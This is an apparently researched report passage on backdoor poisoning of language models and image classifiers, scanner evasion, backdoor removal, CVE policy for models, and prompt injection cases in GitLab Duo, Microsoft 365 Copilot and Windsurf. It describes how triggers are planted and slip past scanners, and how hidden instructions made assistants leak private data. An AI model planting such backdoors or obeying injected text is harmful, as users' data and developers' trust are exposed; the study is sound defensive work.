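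These results make the threat look more serious but less likely than the 250-document figure suggests. Poisoning 0.1% of the text took about 500,000 documents. At the inclusion rate Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, an attacker would have to post on nearly 400 million pages to get that many into the training data. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the planted string worked on only 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. They did not try the more effective trigger with so few documents. The estimate of 190,000 pages for 250 documents is probably too low, because the simulated comments averaged under 40 words, while each of Souly's documents was about 1,680 tokens long (tokens are the short pieces into which a language model's text is split).

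### When clean data makes the poison stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean training data can help a backdoor attacker. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of its answers, which contained numbers and no German words, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. The copy never answered in German. They then added to the training data 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. With this larger dataset, the copy answered in German 72.0% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

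Longer training doesn't explain this, because the model still gave no German answers when Clarke and colleagues trained it on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps. With twenty times as many poisoned lists, at most 4.0% of its answers were in German.

They explain that poisoned examples are ambiguous on their own. Each contains both the task (number lists) and the trigger (Michael), so training can attribute the German to either. It links the German to the task, because the task is the larger feature and needs a smaller adjustment. Later questions don't ask for number lists, so the model doesn't answer them in German. Adding clean number lists without Michael rules out the task and leaves only the name to account for the German. The clinic's attacker would have the same problem if a developer fine-tuned on only the ten poisoned X-rays. Training could make the model label them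 all "healthy" by lowering every score, without teaching it to respond to the white corner.

Clarke and colleagues put this into a formula. With *p* poisoned and *n* clean examples, the fraction of the hidden trait that appears when the trigger is present is

1 / (1 + *h*/*p* + *h*/(*g* + *qn*))

Here *q* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. Training also pulls the model towards its original state, as if the data included *g* extra honest examples of the task alone and *h* of the trigger alone, where *h* is much larger than *g*. The researchers illustrate the formula with *g* = 50 and *h* = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, it gives 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples gives 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 76%. The researchers chose the constants to fit, so the match with the observed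 72% doesn't prove the formula. It also doesn't explain why a second model, Gemma, learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones.

An experiment on handwritten digits is closer to the clinic's case. The researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. When they tested the patch on 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had not poisoned, the model called 9.8% of the patched images 7. After they added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4, that share rose to 60.5%, while the model called at most 0.3% of the unpatched images 7. On the digits 0 to 4, the patch nearly always worked, with or without the clean images. So in this experiment the clean data spread an existing backdoor to new digits, which is a weaker effect than creating a backdoor.

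Apart from the digit classifier, the experiments used two small language models and poisoned data that the researchers had made themselves. They still show that one natural safety check can miss poisoned data. Someone who tests a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone could find nothing wrong, approve it, and end up with a backdoor after combining it with the rest of the training data.

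Sanderson and colleagues found a similar gap between stages of training. Developers usually teach a language model to follow instructions first, and then train it on people's preferences between answers. When the researchers poisoned 2% of the refusal examples in the first stage, a trigger phrase produced harmful answers over 90% of the time, but clean preference training brought that close to zero. In their smallest model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and no more than 1% of the preference data made the trigger work nearly 100% of the time. Reaching that rate through the preference data alone required poisoning 2% of it. A developer who checked each stage separately would underestimate the danger of poisoning both.

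### Evasion attacks

The man who needed a clean X-ray for his visa changed nothing in the model. His attack is a single optimisation with the weights *θ* held fixed:

choose *δ* to maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*), with no pixel of *δ* larger than *ε*

The attacker looks for the change *δ* that makes the model's answer for image *x* as wrong as possible without altering any pixel by more than a small amount *ε*. To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker instead minimises the loss for that answer. The calculation is quick because it requires no retraining.

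Faint changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a model's score. For example, a model might multiply each of 10,000 pixels by a weight and add the results, with some weights positive, some negative, and an average size of 0.01. Changing each pixel by 0.011 in whichever direction lowers the score reduces it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.011 = 1.1, so a sick patient's score of 1 becomes −0.1. Each pixel changes by about three of 256 brightness levels.

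Gu and colleagues call such inputs bugs in models that nobody has tampered with, whereas a backdoor is something an attacker has added. A developer who kept an earlier, unpoisoned version of a model can remove the backdoor by going back to it, but this doesn't prevent evasion, because the earlier version has the same weakness. Gu and colleagues also expect backdoors to remain a threat even if evasion can be prevented, because neural networks are meant to recognise features of an input and react to them.

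It can be hard to say what counts as evasion. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wears sunglasses to make face recognition harder. That person has altered an input to make a model fail, but few people would call it an attack.

### Looking for a backdoor

Accuracy tests are nearly useless for finding backdoors, because the attacker also aims to pass them. Microsoft's scanner instead looks for traces of the poisoning. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored ones tend to reproduce the poisoned examples when prompted in a certain way. The scanner collects these fragments, picks out strings that might be triggers and measures how each affects the model. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output unusually predictable. Part of a trigger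 is often enough to set off the behaviour, so the scanner does not need to find the exact phrase.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed response, and flagged none of 13 clean models. Thirteen models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13, and that error rate would be too high for a site hosting two million models. Microsoft says that the scanner needs access to the model's weights and works less well when the trigger leads to varied outputs, such as insecure code.

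A trigger can be a trait of the user rather than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to people obsessed with a fictional series. The researchers drew 512 text samples from the model to test whether its output would reveal the backdoor, as Microsoft's method requires, and only one sample was related to the backdoor.

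Attackers who know how a scanner works can also try to evade it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger from the weights alone, without running the model, for 14 out of 14 backdoors in two small language models. The method succeeded in 0 out of 16 cases against an attacker who had adapted to it, and the adaptation did not weaken the backdoor. Scanning is therefore useful when it finds something, but a clean scan is little evidence that a careful attacker hasn't planted a backdoor.

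### Repair when no line of code is wrong

The clinic example involves no software bug. The training program minimised the loss correctly, and the loading software reads *w* = −2.5 correctly. Musser and colleagues point out that "patching" a model may require expensive retraining, may be impossible, and may make the model worse at its ordinary tasks.

The most reliable repair is to find the poisoned examples, delete them and train again from the start. Retraining without the ten X-rays brings *w* back to exactly 0. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of ways to make models forget data, calls retraining the gold standard but says it takes too much computing for modern language models. Retraining a small X-ray classifier may take an afternoon, but finding the bad examples can be harder. Hu and colleagues warn that a filter would have to catch nearly all the poison, and that their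 poison reads like ordinary text.

*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes another defence, which is to paraphrase the training text before using it, in the hope of removing hidden signals. When Graf and colleagues tested rewriting, it removed odd strings such as gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims that an attacker might plant. It is expected that false claims would survive, because a good paraphrase preserves meaning.

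Developers who can't retrain from scratch can keep training the poisoned model on clean data and hope that the backdoor fades. Studies conflict on whether this works. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) reports one of the most encouraging results, for models that several parties train together without pooling their data.

| Study | Clean training after the poisoning | What happened to the effect |
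|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Retraining a detector of American road signs on Swedish ones | Accuracy was 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with it |
| Souly and colleagues | At least 1,700 more steps of pretraining | It faded slowly, at different speeds in different runs |
| Hu and colleagues | Three stages that turn a language model into an agent | It worked on 92.0% of requests after the first stage and 92.7% after the last |
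| Sanderson and colleagues | Training on people's preferences | It fell close to zero |
| Graf and colleagues | Instruction training | About 40% of a planted bias remained in the smallest model, and under 15% in one about ten times larger |
| *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* | Fine-tuning on the other parties' data | The model quickly forgot it |

Whether a backdoor survives later training may depend partly on what the clean data covers. The federated study suggests that backdoors fade quickly when the remaining data contradicts them. Sanderson's preference training directly addressed the harmful requests that the backdoor unlocked. Hu's clean stages taught the model to use a computer and included nothing that contradicted a rule about one particular trigger. Model size doesn't consistently predict persistence either, since Hu's backdoor grew stronger in larger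 models while Graf's bias, which had no trigger, faded more in them.

A backdoor may remain even when its success rate is near zero. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training only deactivates it, because a little poison in the second stage is then enough to bring it back. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) finds that methods designed to make a model forget a backdoor can stop the original trigger from working but leave a weaker or slightly different one. The usual tests miss this because they try only the original trigger.

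Removal works best when someone has already found the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports experiments at the French research institute Inria on models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers could suppress the switch by turning off certain internal features, but the features that recognised the trigger were not always the ones that controlled the behaviour. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) suggests that training may also remove backdoors whose triggers are unknown. In Llama models, training that removed one backdoor often removed others it had not targeted, but backdoors that produce a fixed phrase almost always survived. Microsoft's scanner finds fixed-phrase backdoors most easily, so scanning and this kind of training could complement each other.

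*Be Kind, Rewrite* says that nobody yet knows how to remove backdoors effectively from deployed models. That is too pessimistic for a small model with a known trigger, but fair for a large one whose trigger nobody has found. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which works whatever the trigger is. Once the clinic knows about the white square, it can do something even simpler and black out the corners of every X-ray. This sets *c* to 0, so the value of *w* no longer matters.

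Neither measure fixes the models other people have built from the poisoned one. The Swedish sign detector inherited its backdoor from the American one, even though its owner had trained it only on clean pictures. If the American model's developer published corrected weights, the Swedish detector would still misread signs with a yellow square until its owner learned of the problem and retrained it.

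## Whether a model itself should receive a CVE identifier

If the American sign detector were an ordinary program, its developer could publish a CVE record listing the affected versions, and a scanner could alert the owner of the Swedish detector built from it. People who work on vulnerabilities disagree about whether a CVE record can cover a model in the same way.

In 2020, Spring and colleagues explored the question with two thought experiments. They imagined one CVE identifier for the method used to train most modern models, and another for two object detectors that a patterned T-shirt could fool.

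### An identifier for a training method

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a model, moves each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. In March 2020 CERT/CC warned in a note, VU#425163, that an attacker who can influence the inputs to a classifier trained this way can make it give whatever label the attacker wants. Finding the right input takes between seconds and weeks on ordinary computers.

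The note gives several examples. An attacker can supply an audio clip that a speech recogniser transcribes as text the attacker has chosen. Specially made glasses frames can make a face recogniser identify the wearer as someone else. In a 2019 demonstration on a closed road, stickers on the surface made a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes.

CERT/CC notified no vendors because the problem isn't specific to any product. It knew of no practical solution but recommended training models on crafted inputs and protecting the models with the usual layers of security. It gave the problem a VU# number but no CVE identifier.

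The note's formal statement is too strong if read literally, because it implies that for any limit *ε*, however small, an attacker can find a smaller change that gives the input a different label. In the earlier example with 10,000 pixels, changing each pixel by 0.011 altered the diagnosis, but changing each by 0.001 would lower the score by at most 0.1 and leave the diagnosis correct.

### The rules of 2020 and the current rules

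CERT/CC is a CNA, so Spring and colleagues asked whether the organization could justify a CVE identifier for the note under version 3.0 of the CVE rules. That version did not strictly define a vulnerability and left most decisions to each CNA.

If a product's owner decided that something was a vulnerability, other parties had to accept that decision. A standards body can fill the owner's role for some algorithms. For example, the Internet Engineering Task Force published the specification for MD5, which computes a short fingerprint of a file. Gradient descent, which has been used to train neural networks since the 1980s, has no owner or maintainer.

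A CNA could also count a violation of a product's security policy as a vulnerability. Spring and colleagues suggested that a classifier's acceptable error rate could serve as such a policy, because an attacker can push errors above that rate by submitting inputs that would otherwise be rare. Finally, a CNA could count a flaw that had a negative impact, and the impact on some systems that use gradient descent would clearly be negative.

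The number of identifiers depended on whether there was a secure way to use the method. Computers make small rounding errors in calculations with fractions, but programmers know how to handle these safely, so each program that fails to do so gets its own identifier, such as CVE-2006-6499. Spring and colleagues knew of no secure way to train a model with gradient descent, so they concluded that the note should receive a CVE identifier and that this one identifier should cover every affected system.

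The CVE Program's current rules, version 4.2.0, have similar clauses with some important differences.

| Subject | Version 3.0 | Version 4.2.0 | Effect on the gradient-descent note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's judgement | 7.1.1: others MUST accept that a vulnerability exists | 4.1.1: other CNAs SHOULD accept it | None, because the method has no maker |
| Security policy | 7.1.2: a violation SHOULD count | The definition covers explicit and implicit policies, but requires a weakness in a product | Someone has to say what the product is |
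| Harm | 7.1.3: a negative impact MAY count | 4.1.2: a flaw without security impact SHOULD NOT count | Some systems suffer harm, but others don't |
| Shared methods | 7.2.5: one identifier if there is no secure way to use the method | 4.2.14: the same | One identifier, if no use is secure |
| Public availability | 7.4.7: no identifier for products that are neither licensable nor publicly available | 4.2.10: products that were never public SHOULD NOT get one | None, because anyone can use the method |
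| Doubtful cases | Mostly left to the CNA | 4.4.3: a CNA that can't decide SHOULD assign one | Favours an identifier |

The case for giving a flaw in gradient descent an identifier is weaker under version 4.2.0, which defines a vulnerability as starting with "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product". A CVE record must also name at least one affected product. Gradient descent is a mathematical procedure that thousands of products use, and it has no version numbers.

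The argument for a single identifier also depends on what counts as a secure way to use gradient descent. A clinic might run a classifier only on images that come straight from its own scanner. The model would have the same weakness, but an outsider couldn't exploit it by submitting a crafted image. If that counts as secure use, the same clause would require a separate identifier for each known vulnerable implementation. Spring and colleagues' reading works only if the clause is about training a model, not using it.

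### Weakness or vulnerability

Several researchers and analysts at CERT/CC thought that VU#425163 belonged in a catalogue of weaknesses such as CWE. Their concerns included that nobody owned the algorithm and that some models never receive input from an attacker. They also pointed out that many organisations require staff to promptly fix every flaw with a CVE identifier, which would be impossible here. Spring and colleagues left open whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change.

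The analysts have the better argument under the current definition, because the note covers a general type of error rather than an instance of it in a particular product. CWE already had a suitable entry in 2020, CWE-1039, for automated recognition systems that don't adequately detect or handle crafted inputs. According to Cisco, a CWE AI Working Group has since brought together experts to develop AI-related entries. These help developers avoid weaknesses when they design a product, but a scanner can't use a CWE entry to identify which computers are affected.

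### How the severity score reached 10.0

Spring and colleagues also tried to score the gradient-descent problem with CVSS 3.1, which is based on the "reasonable worst case impact". In the worst case, an attacker can work over a network and automate the attack, without an account or a user's help. The attack can affect a whole car or robot as well as its model, which counts as a change of scope in CVSS. A wrong answer seriously damages integrity and a car crash seriously damages availability, so the problem gets the maximum score of 10.0, even with no loss of confidentiality.

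The CVSS formula gives these answers 5.76 for impact and 3.89 for ease of exploitation. It adds the two numbers, multiplies the total by 1.08 because the scope has changed, and caps the result of 10.4 at 10. For the clinic's classifier, if the scope doesn't change and the attack seriously damages only integrity, the score is 7.5 with the other answers unchanged. If a wrong classification could do only minor harm, the score would be 5.3.

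A single identifier for gradient descent would have to cover all those cases, so its score would be of little use for judging any particular system. Spring and colleagues thought a score of 10.0 was probably unreasonable and suspected that CVSS doesn't suit such flaws. CERT/CC left the questions behind the score unanswered in its own note.

### A T-shirt that fools two detectors

The second thought experiment started from a real attack. Xu and colleagues designed a T-shirt pattern that could hide its wearer from two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2. Both were trained on COCO, a widely used set of labelled photographs. Spring and colleagues imagined an identifier, "CVE-tee", for versions of these models that anyone could download.

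A trained model is much more like a product than gradient descent is. It has a defined version and may stay in use for years. YOLOv2, for instance, had been available since 2016. Advice to users can also be more specific. A company that uses a detector to spot people on its premises could require a uniform and have guards enforce the rule. It could also switch to infrared cameras, which are harder to fool with a pattern because printing one on a T-shirt isn't enough.

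But it's hard to decide which models the identifier should cover. Faster R-CNN's developers first released it for MATLAB and later for Python, and other people made versions for PyTorch, TensorFlow and Keras. Under the current CVE rules, products should generally share an identifier only if they share the vulnerable code. Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2 have different structures and weights, so CVE-tee would probably have to be split into at least two identifiers. The rules don't specify whether a model's weights count as code.

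Spring and colleagues also noted that every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences. Every released model could therefore have an open CVE identifier, usually with a critical severity score. They saw some value in this because it would warn people to think carefully before using a model where security matters. But a warning that applies to every model doesn't help anyone choose between them. Researchers might also share fewer models if they saw an identifier as a criticism of their work.

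They expected no more than several hundred model identifiers a year, compared with about 20,000 CVE identifiers of all kinds in 2019. The total has since grown, and the CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025) report 46,959 records for the previous year. Several hundred more would be a small addition, but Hugging Face alone has more than two million models, and anyone could report a crafted input for any of them.

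The people who handle reports have little time for this. The CVE Program (2026) held an online forum in July about using AI to find vulnerabilities, and some participants said the number of reports had grown tenfold or more. Many also complained about duplicates, false positives and ordinary bugs presented as vulnerabilities.

### NVIDIA's argument against model identifiers

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVE identifiers should generally cover the software that loads and uses a model. NVIDIA suggests asking two questions about any proposed identifier for a model: whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA answers no to both in almost all cases.

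It gives four main reasons: the model works as trained, the same attacks affect all models, an identifier wouldn't lead to a fix, and the fault lies in the application.

**The model works as trained.** When a model mislabels an X-ray crafted to cause an error, it has still done its calculation correctly. NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in text submitted to a website. The database runs the commands as designed, and the flaw is in the website, which passed them on.

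But an algorithm that works as specified can still have a CVE identifier. MD5 computes exactly the fingerprint that its specification requires, and CVE-2004-2761 covers attackers' ability to make two different files with the same fingerprint. This matters because people used MD5 to check that nobody had changed a file. Whether a model should receive an identifier therefore depends on whether people reasonably rely on it to resist an attacker, as they do with a face recogniser that unlocks a phone but not with a program that sorts holiday photographs.

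The obstacle in the CVE rules is different for the models that people rely on most for security, such as face recognisers and spam filters. These models are imperfect detectors, so the clause on imperfect detection (4.1.6) would normally rule out an identifier for a way to evade them.

NVIDIA also describes the CVE definition too narrowly when it says that a vulnerability must violate a "guarantee" of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Under the CVE rules, violating an implicit policy is enough. For example, a hospital can reasonably expect that a white square in the corner of an X-ray won't change the diagnosis, even if the classifier's developer never promised this.

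NVIDIA argues that anyone with unrestricted access to a model can attack it with crafted inputs or try to copy it, so an identifier for one model adds nothing to what is already known about all models. This is a good objection to giving an identifier to every model that crafted inputs can fool.

The CVE rules provide a single identifier for a specification that has no secure use, so a problem isn't ineligible just because it is universal. Belonging to a known class doesn't by itself rule out a flaw either. Memory errors are a known class, but each one gets an identifier because it occurs at a particular place in a particular program.

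A flaw in a model could be equally specific if a fixed trigger worked reliably on one version and not on others. Most evasion attacks don't rely on a fixed trigger. An attacker can calculate new changes for each X-ray, and so can produce a practically unlimited number of images that fool the clinic's classifier. Giving each image an identifier would be like giving one to every computer virus that an antivirus program misses.

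Under the CVE rules, CNAs should assign identifiers whether or not a fix is available, so the lack of a fix wouldn't by itself rule out an identifier for a model. NVIDIA describes the purpose of identifiers more narrowly, as tracking "discrete, fixable weaknesses". But many models have versions, so a developer can respond to a weakness by withdrawing version 1.0 and releasing version 1.1 with new weights.

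NVIDIA's point is still strong for evasion attacks, because a new version of the model may be just as vulnerable. Nobody could repair MD5, but its users could switch to a stronger algorithm. But if the clinic replaces its classifier with another trained by gradient descent, the man who needs a clean X-ray can repeat his calculations on the new model. A CVE record would have to list every future version as affected or mislead users by listing version 1.1 as fixed. Retraining without the poisoned examples can completely remove a backdoor, however, so a record could correctly list the retrained version as fixed.

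Users would also need a way to tell whether they had the affected model. Spring and colleagues pointed out that makers rarely reveal which models or algorithms their products contain. Scanners might therefore never match a model's identifier to any installed product. Fine-tuning makes matching harder because it changes a model's weights. The Swedish sign detector has different weights from the American one, so its file has a different checksum, and its owner would have to record which model it came from.

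**The fault lies in the application.** NVIDIA says that applications should control access to a model, watch for suspicious queries and filter the model's outputs. This is good advice for some attacks, such as copying a model by sending it thousands of queries, because the application can limit the number of queries and return less detailed answers.

A CVE identifier is less helpful for crafted inputs. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, but they have no similar way to separate an X-ray's original content from an attacker's changes. Limiting queries doesn't help either, because an attacker with a copy of the model can do the calculations on that copy and submit only one image.

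The clinic's image viewer would have to recognise that this one picture was crafted. But such a check would be another imperfect detector, so missing the picture shouldn't normally count as a vulnerability in the viewer. Under NVIDIA's approach, neither the model nor the application would then receive a CVE identifier for the problem. That may be the right outcome, because the problem is a general weakness with no reliable fix and doesn't show that the application's programmers made a mistake.

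NVIDIA's reasons are compatible with the rule against refusing an identifier solely because of the type of technology (4.2.3), as long as a CNA considers each case individually. A CNA that adopted NVIDIA's title as a policy and rejected every report about a model would break that rule. Some companies want the CVE system to do more. For example, Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* calls for adding new AI vulnerability standards to established programmes, including CVE.

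### Deliberately backdoored weights

NVIDIA's one exception is a model with a deliberate backdoor, which it accepts may deserve a CVE identifier because the poisoned weights are "a discrete, trackable artifact". Even then, it often prefers other measures, such as checking where training data came from and whether it is authentic.

The exception for backdoored models is hard to reconcile with the argument that a model is sound if it works as trained, because a backdoored model also works as trained. Backdoors differ from most evasion attacks because the trigger is reproducible, is specific to particular weights, and can be removed by replacing those weights. These are good reasons to assign a CVE identifier, but they would apply equally to a trigger that nobody had planted.

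If a faulty scanner put a white square on ten sick patients' X-rays and a clerk mislabelled them all as healthy, training on those images would give the model the same backdoor as the attacker's ten did. Anyone who discovered it could exploit it just as easily, and the clinic would need the same repair. The CVE definition doesn't require a flaw to be deliberate, so it would be odd to allow an identifier for the planted backdoor and refuse one for the accidental backdoor.

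Intent does matter in the clauses that exclude general-purpose malicious code (4.1.7) and allow identifiers for products modified to become malicious (4.1.8). How these clauses apply to a model depends on how it got its backdoor.

| How the backdoor got there | Closest clause | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder replaces the weights in version 1.1 of an honest model | 4.1.8 | A CNA may assign an identifier and list version 1.0 as unaffected |
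| An honest developer trains a model on data that somebody else has poisoned | 4.1.8, if its "supply chain compromises" include poisoned data | A CNA may assign an identifier, though there may be no clean version |
| An attacker trains a backdoored model and publishes it under a new name | Neither fits well | Depends on the CNA's judgement |
| A contractor delivers a backdoored model to a single customer | 4.2.10, on products that were never public | A CNA should not assign an identifier |

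The third case, a model built to be malicious, is the hardest. The ban on malicious code may cover it, since nobody altered a good product. But unlike ransomware, which is of no use to its victims, this classifier could diagnose nearly every patient correctly and stay in use at hospitals for years. It is also unclear whether model weights count as code.

A closer comparison for the backdoored classifier is a router whose maker has hidden an administrator account in it. Both are useful products with a hidden way in. CNAs assign identifiers for such accounts, even though the maker put them there and a clean version may never have existed. A CNA could therefore apply the general definition to the classifier and assign an identifier.

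An identifier would be most useful for a popular model that other people have built on. If only a few people have downloaded the model, the hosting site can remove it and contact them. A CNA also needs reasonable evidence that the backdoor exists. Demonstrating a working trigger would provide that, but a warning from a backdoor scanner might not be enough.

### Face ID and Proofpoint

Two existing CVE identifiers involve flaws in what a model did or revealed. One of them, CVE-2019-8760, concerns Face ID, Apple's face-recognition system. Apple fixed the flaw by "improving Face ID machine learning models", so Spring and colleagues thought this might already be a CVE identifier for a trained model. They could not examine the case closely because Apple hadn't released details of its response.

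The Face ID case is good evidence that a flaw in a model can be fixed. Apple improved the models and could deliver them in a software update. The case is weaker evidence that a model can have its own CVE identifier, because the flaw was in Face ID, a security feature that Apple controls from the camera to the lock screen. Apple could say what the feature was supposed to prevent, which the developer of a general-purpose object detector usually can't.

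CVE-2019-20634 concerns Proofpoint Email Protection, which filters out malicious emails. The product put its classifier's scores in email headers. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an attacker could collect these scores, train a copy of the classifier on them, and learn from the copy how to write malicious emails that get better scores. The CVE Program's *CVE-2019-20634* shows that MITRE assigned the identifier and links to Proofpoint's security advisory.

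This case supports NVIDIA's view. The classifier may have scored every email as intended, but the surrounding product exposed those scores to attackers in the email headers. Proofpoint could remove the scores from the headers without changing the model's weights. The record also lists the whole email product as affected, not its classifier.

INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) gives the flaw a low severity score of 3.7, far below the 10.0 in the thought experiment. CERT.hr's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) lists a score of 4.3 under an older version of CVSS, based on a partial loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity or availability. That score reflects what attackers could learn about the classifier, but not the damage from any malicious email they then got past it. Spring and colleagues counted such later damage when they included a car crash in the score for gradient descent. A score can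 therefore depend more on how far the scorer follows the consequences than on the flaw itself.

Both identifiers cover a finished product with a clear security purpose and a maker who could change it, so neither case settles what a CNA should do about a standalone model that people download and use in many products.

### The CVE Program's unpublished playbook

The CVE Program has been working on its own guidance. Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* dates the start of the programme's AI Working Group to August 2024. By December the group had 30 members and had prepared a survey on which AI problems should be eligible for CVE identifiers, according to the minutes of a CVE Program board meeting. At that meeting, a board member urged the programme to set limits soon, because outside organisations might otherwise define the scope of CVE for AI and do so inconsistently.

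In January 2025 the group was writing a document on the programme's position. The board would review it before the programme sent guidance to CNAs, and CVE Program minutes show that the board also wanted a blog post on the findings. By the end of April, the CVE Program expected to review a first draft of an "AI Playbook" on 12 May, along with a proposal to add AI tags to CVE records. Tags would make records about AI products easier to find, but wouldn't decide which flaws qualify for a CVE identifier.

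The group presented its draft playbook to the board on 1 October 2025. According to the CVE Program's minutes, the playbook is a guide for organisations that release products containing AI. It covers problems such as unsafe deserialisation of models and prompt injection, and is meant to clarify when these problems should get CVE identifiers. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves. This is close to NVIDIA's position, but "most" allows for exceptions, which the minutes don't describe.

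The board was still discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. Members also wanted precise guidance on how to tell vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits, which CERT/CC's analysts had disagreed about in 2020. Another proposal was to put case studies on the CVE website to show how CNAs had made their decisions.

As of early December 2026, the CVE Program does not appear to have published the playbook. The summaries of its October 2025 workshop for CNAs list no session on it, and it does not appear in the notes from the July 2026 forum. The August 2026 revision of the CVE rules added nothing specific to AI, so a CNA that receives a report about a backdoored model must still apply the general rules.

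## Cases that combine software flaws and model attacks

Some attackers enter through one part of a system, change a second and cause damage in a third. The four questions used to classify the clinic's compromises still apply: how the attacker got in, what changed, which security property was lost and who can repair it. But the answers may involve different components and people, and a CVE identifier may cover only one of those components.

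### Why prompt injection has no equivalent of the SQL fix

Suppose the clinic adds a language-model assistant that summarises patients' letters. One letter contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to describe the patient as urgent. The application joins its own instructions and the letter into one prompt, and the model may follow either. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker writes something the assistant will read and never uses the assistant itself.

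David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, as NVIDIA does with attacks on models, is dangerous. A database can receive commands and data separately, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can mark some of the text as data and train the model to ignore instructions there, but the model may follow them anyway. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

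He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Programmers can usually repair one, but with a language model they can only limit what it can do. He recommends that when a model reads text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no access to tools that a stranger couldn't use.

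GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* reproduces CWE-1427, an entry in the standard catalogue of weaknesses. The entry covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that keeps the model from distinguishing users' input from the developer's directives. This wording places the fault in how the product builds the prompt, which suggests that a better method would remove it. But if David C is right, no method removes it completely, and almost every product that feeds outside text to a language model has the weakness.

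In practice, then, whether a case receives a CVE identifier usually depends on the harm. Microsoft (2025) counts a prompt injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as leaking a user's data or taking actions the user didn't intend. This agrees with the CVE clause on security impact (4.1.2). The white text in the patient's letter is a borderline case because the change it makes to a summary matters only if the clinic uses summaries to decide whom to see first.

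GCVE listed 19 CVE records under CWE-1427 by mid-October 2026. One of them, CVE-2025-36730, which appears in CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, is close to Microsoft's line. It covers Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in model, which could follow instructions hidden in a file's name. The description doesn't mention any leaked data or harmful command, and the severity score is only 4.6.

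### What GitLab, Microsoft and Amazon repaired

GitLab is a platform where programmers store code and discuss problems on pages called issues, some of them private. Its assistant, Duo Chat, answers questions about an issue by reading the page. *Prompt injection in combination with markdown links in Duo Chat* (joaxcar, March 2024) showed that an outsider could hide instructions in a comment on a public issue. When someone with more access asked Duo Chat about that issue, the assistant also read a private one and put its contents into the address of a harmless-looking link. Clicking the link sent the contents to the attacker. The injections worked about one time in three.

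According to the report, the model's tendency to follow the comment is "probably hard to remediate", but GitLab could easily fix a separate problem by stopping the chat window from displaying links to unknown sites. In February 2025, GitLab announced that new versions mitigated the flaw, now listed as CVE-2024-3303 with a severity of 6.4, but did not explain what it had changed (GitLab, 2025).

In April GitLab released a change that disables links in the chat window unless they lead to GitLab's own sites or the customer's installation. One of the test prompts for this fix closely resembles joaxcar's attack. But the change came two months after the versions that the CVE record lists as fixed, so it may have been a second layer of defence or a response to a different report. *GitLab Vulnerability 'Highlights the Double-Edged Nature of AI Assistants'* (Abdullahi, 2025) describes another injection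 flaw in Duo, found by Legit Security, that exposed private source code.

When such a record lists a fixed version, the supplier has closed one path from the injected text to the data. The model can still follow instructions injected in another comment, and Duo has had further flaws of this kind. eSecurity Planet's *Multiple GitLab Vulnerabilities Allow Prompt Injection and Data Theft* reports one in Duo's code reviews, where hidden comments could again expose private issues. In October 2026 GitLab published CVE-2026-96893, which could let one user's text make an AI agent run commands in another user's name. GitLab acknowledges in its documentation that Duo's safeguards don't eliminate all vulnerabilities.

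CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an outsider obtain confidential information without an employee clicking a link. The company Aim Security discovered the attack, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes it. The outsider sends an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files and follows the instructions. Its answer includes an image whose web address contains confidential details, and the employee's program sends those details to the attacker when it tries to load the image.

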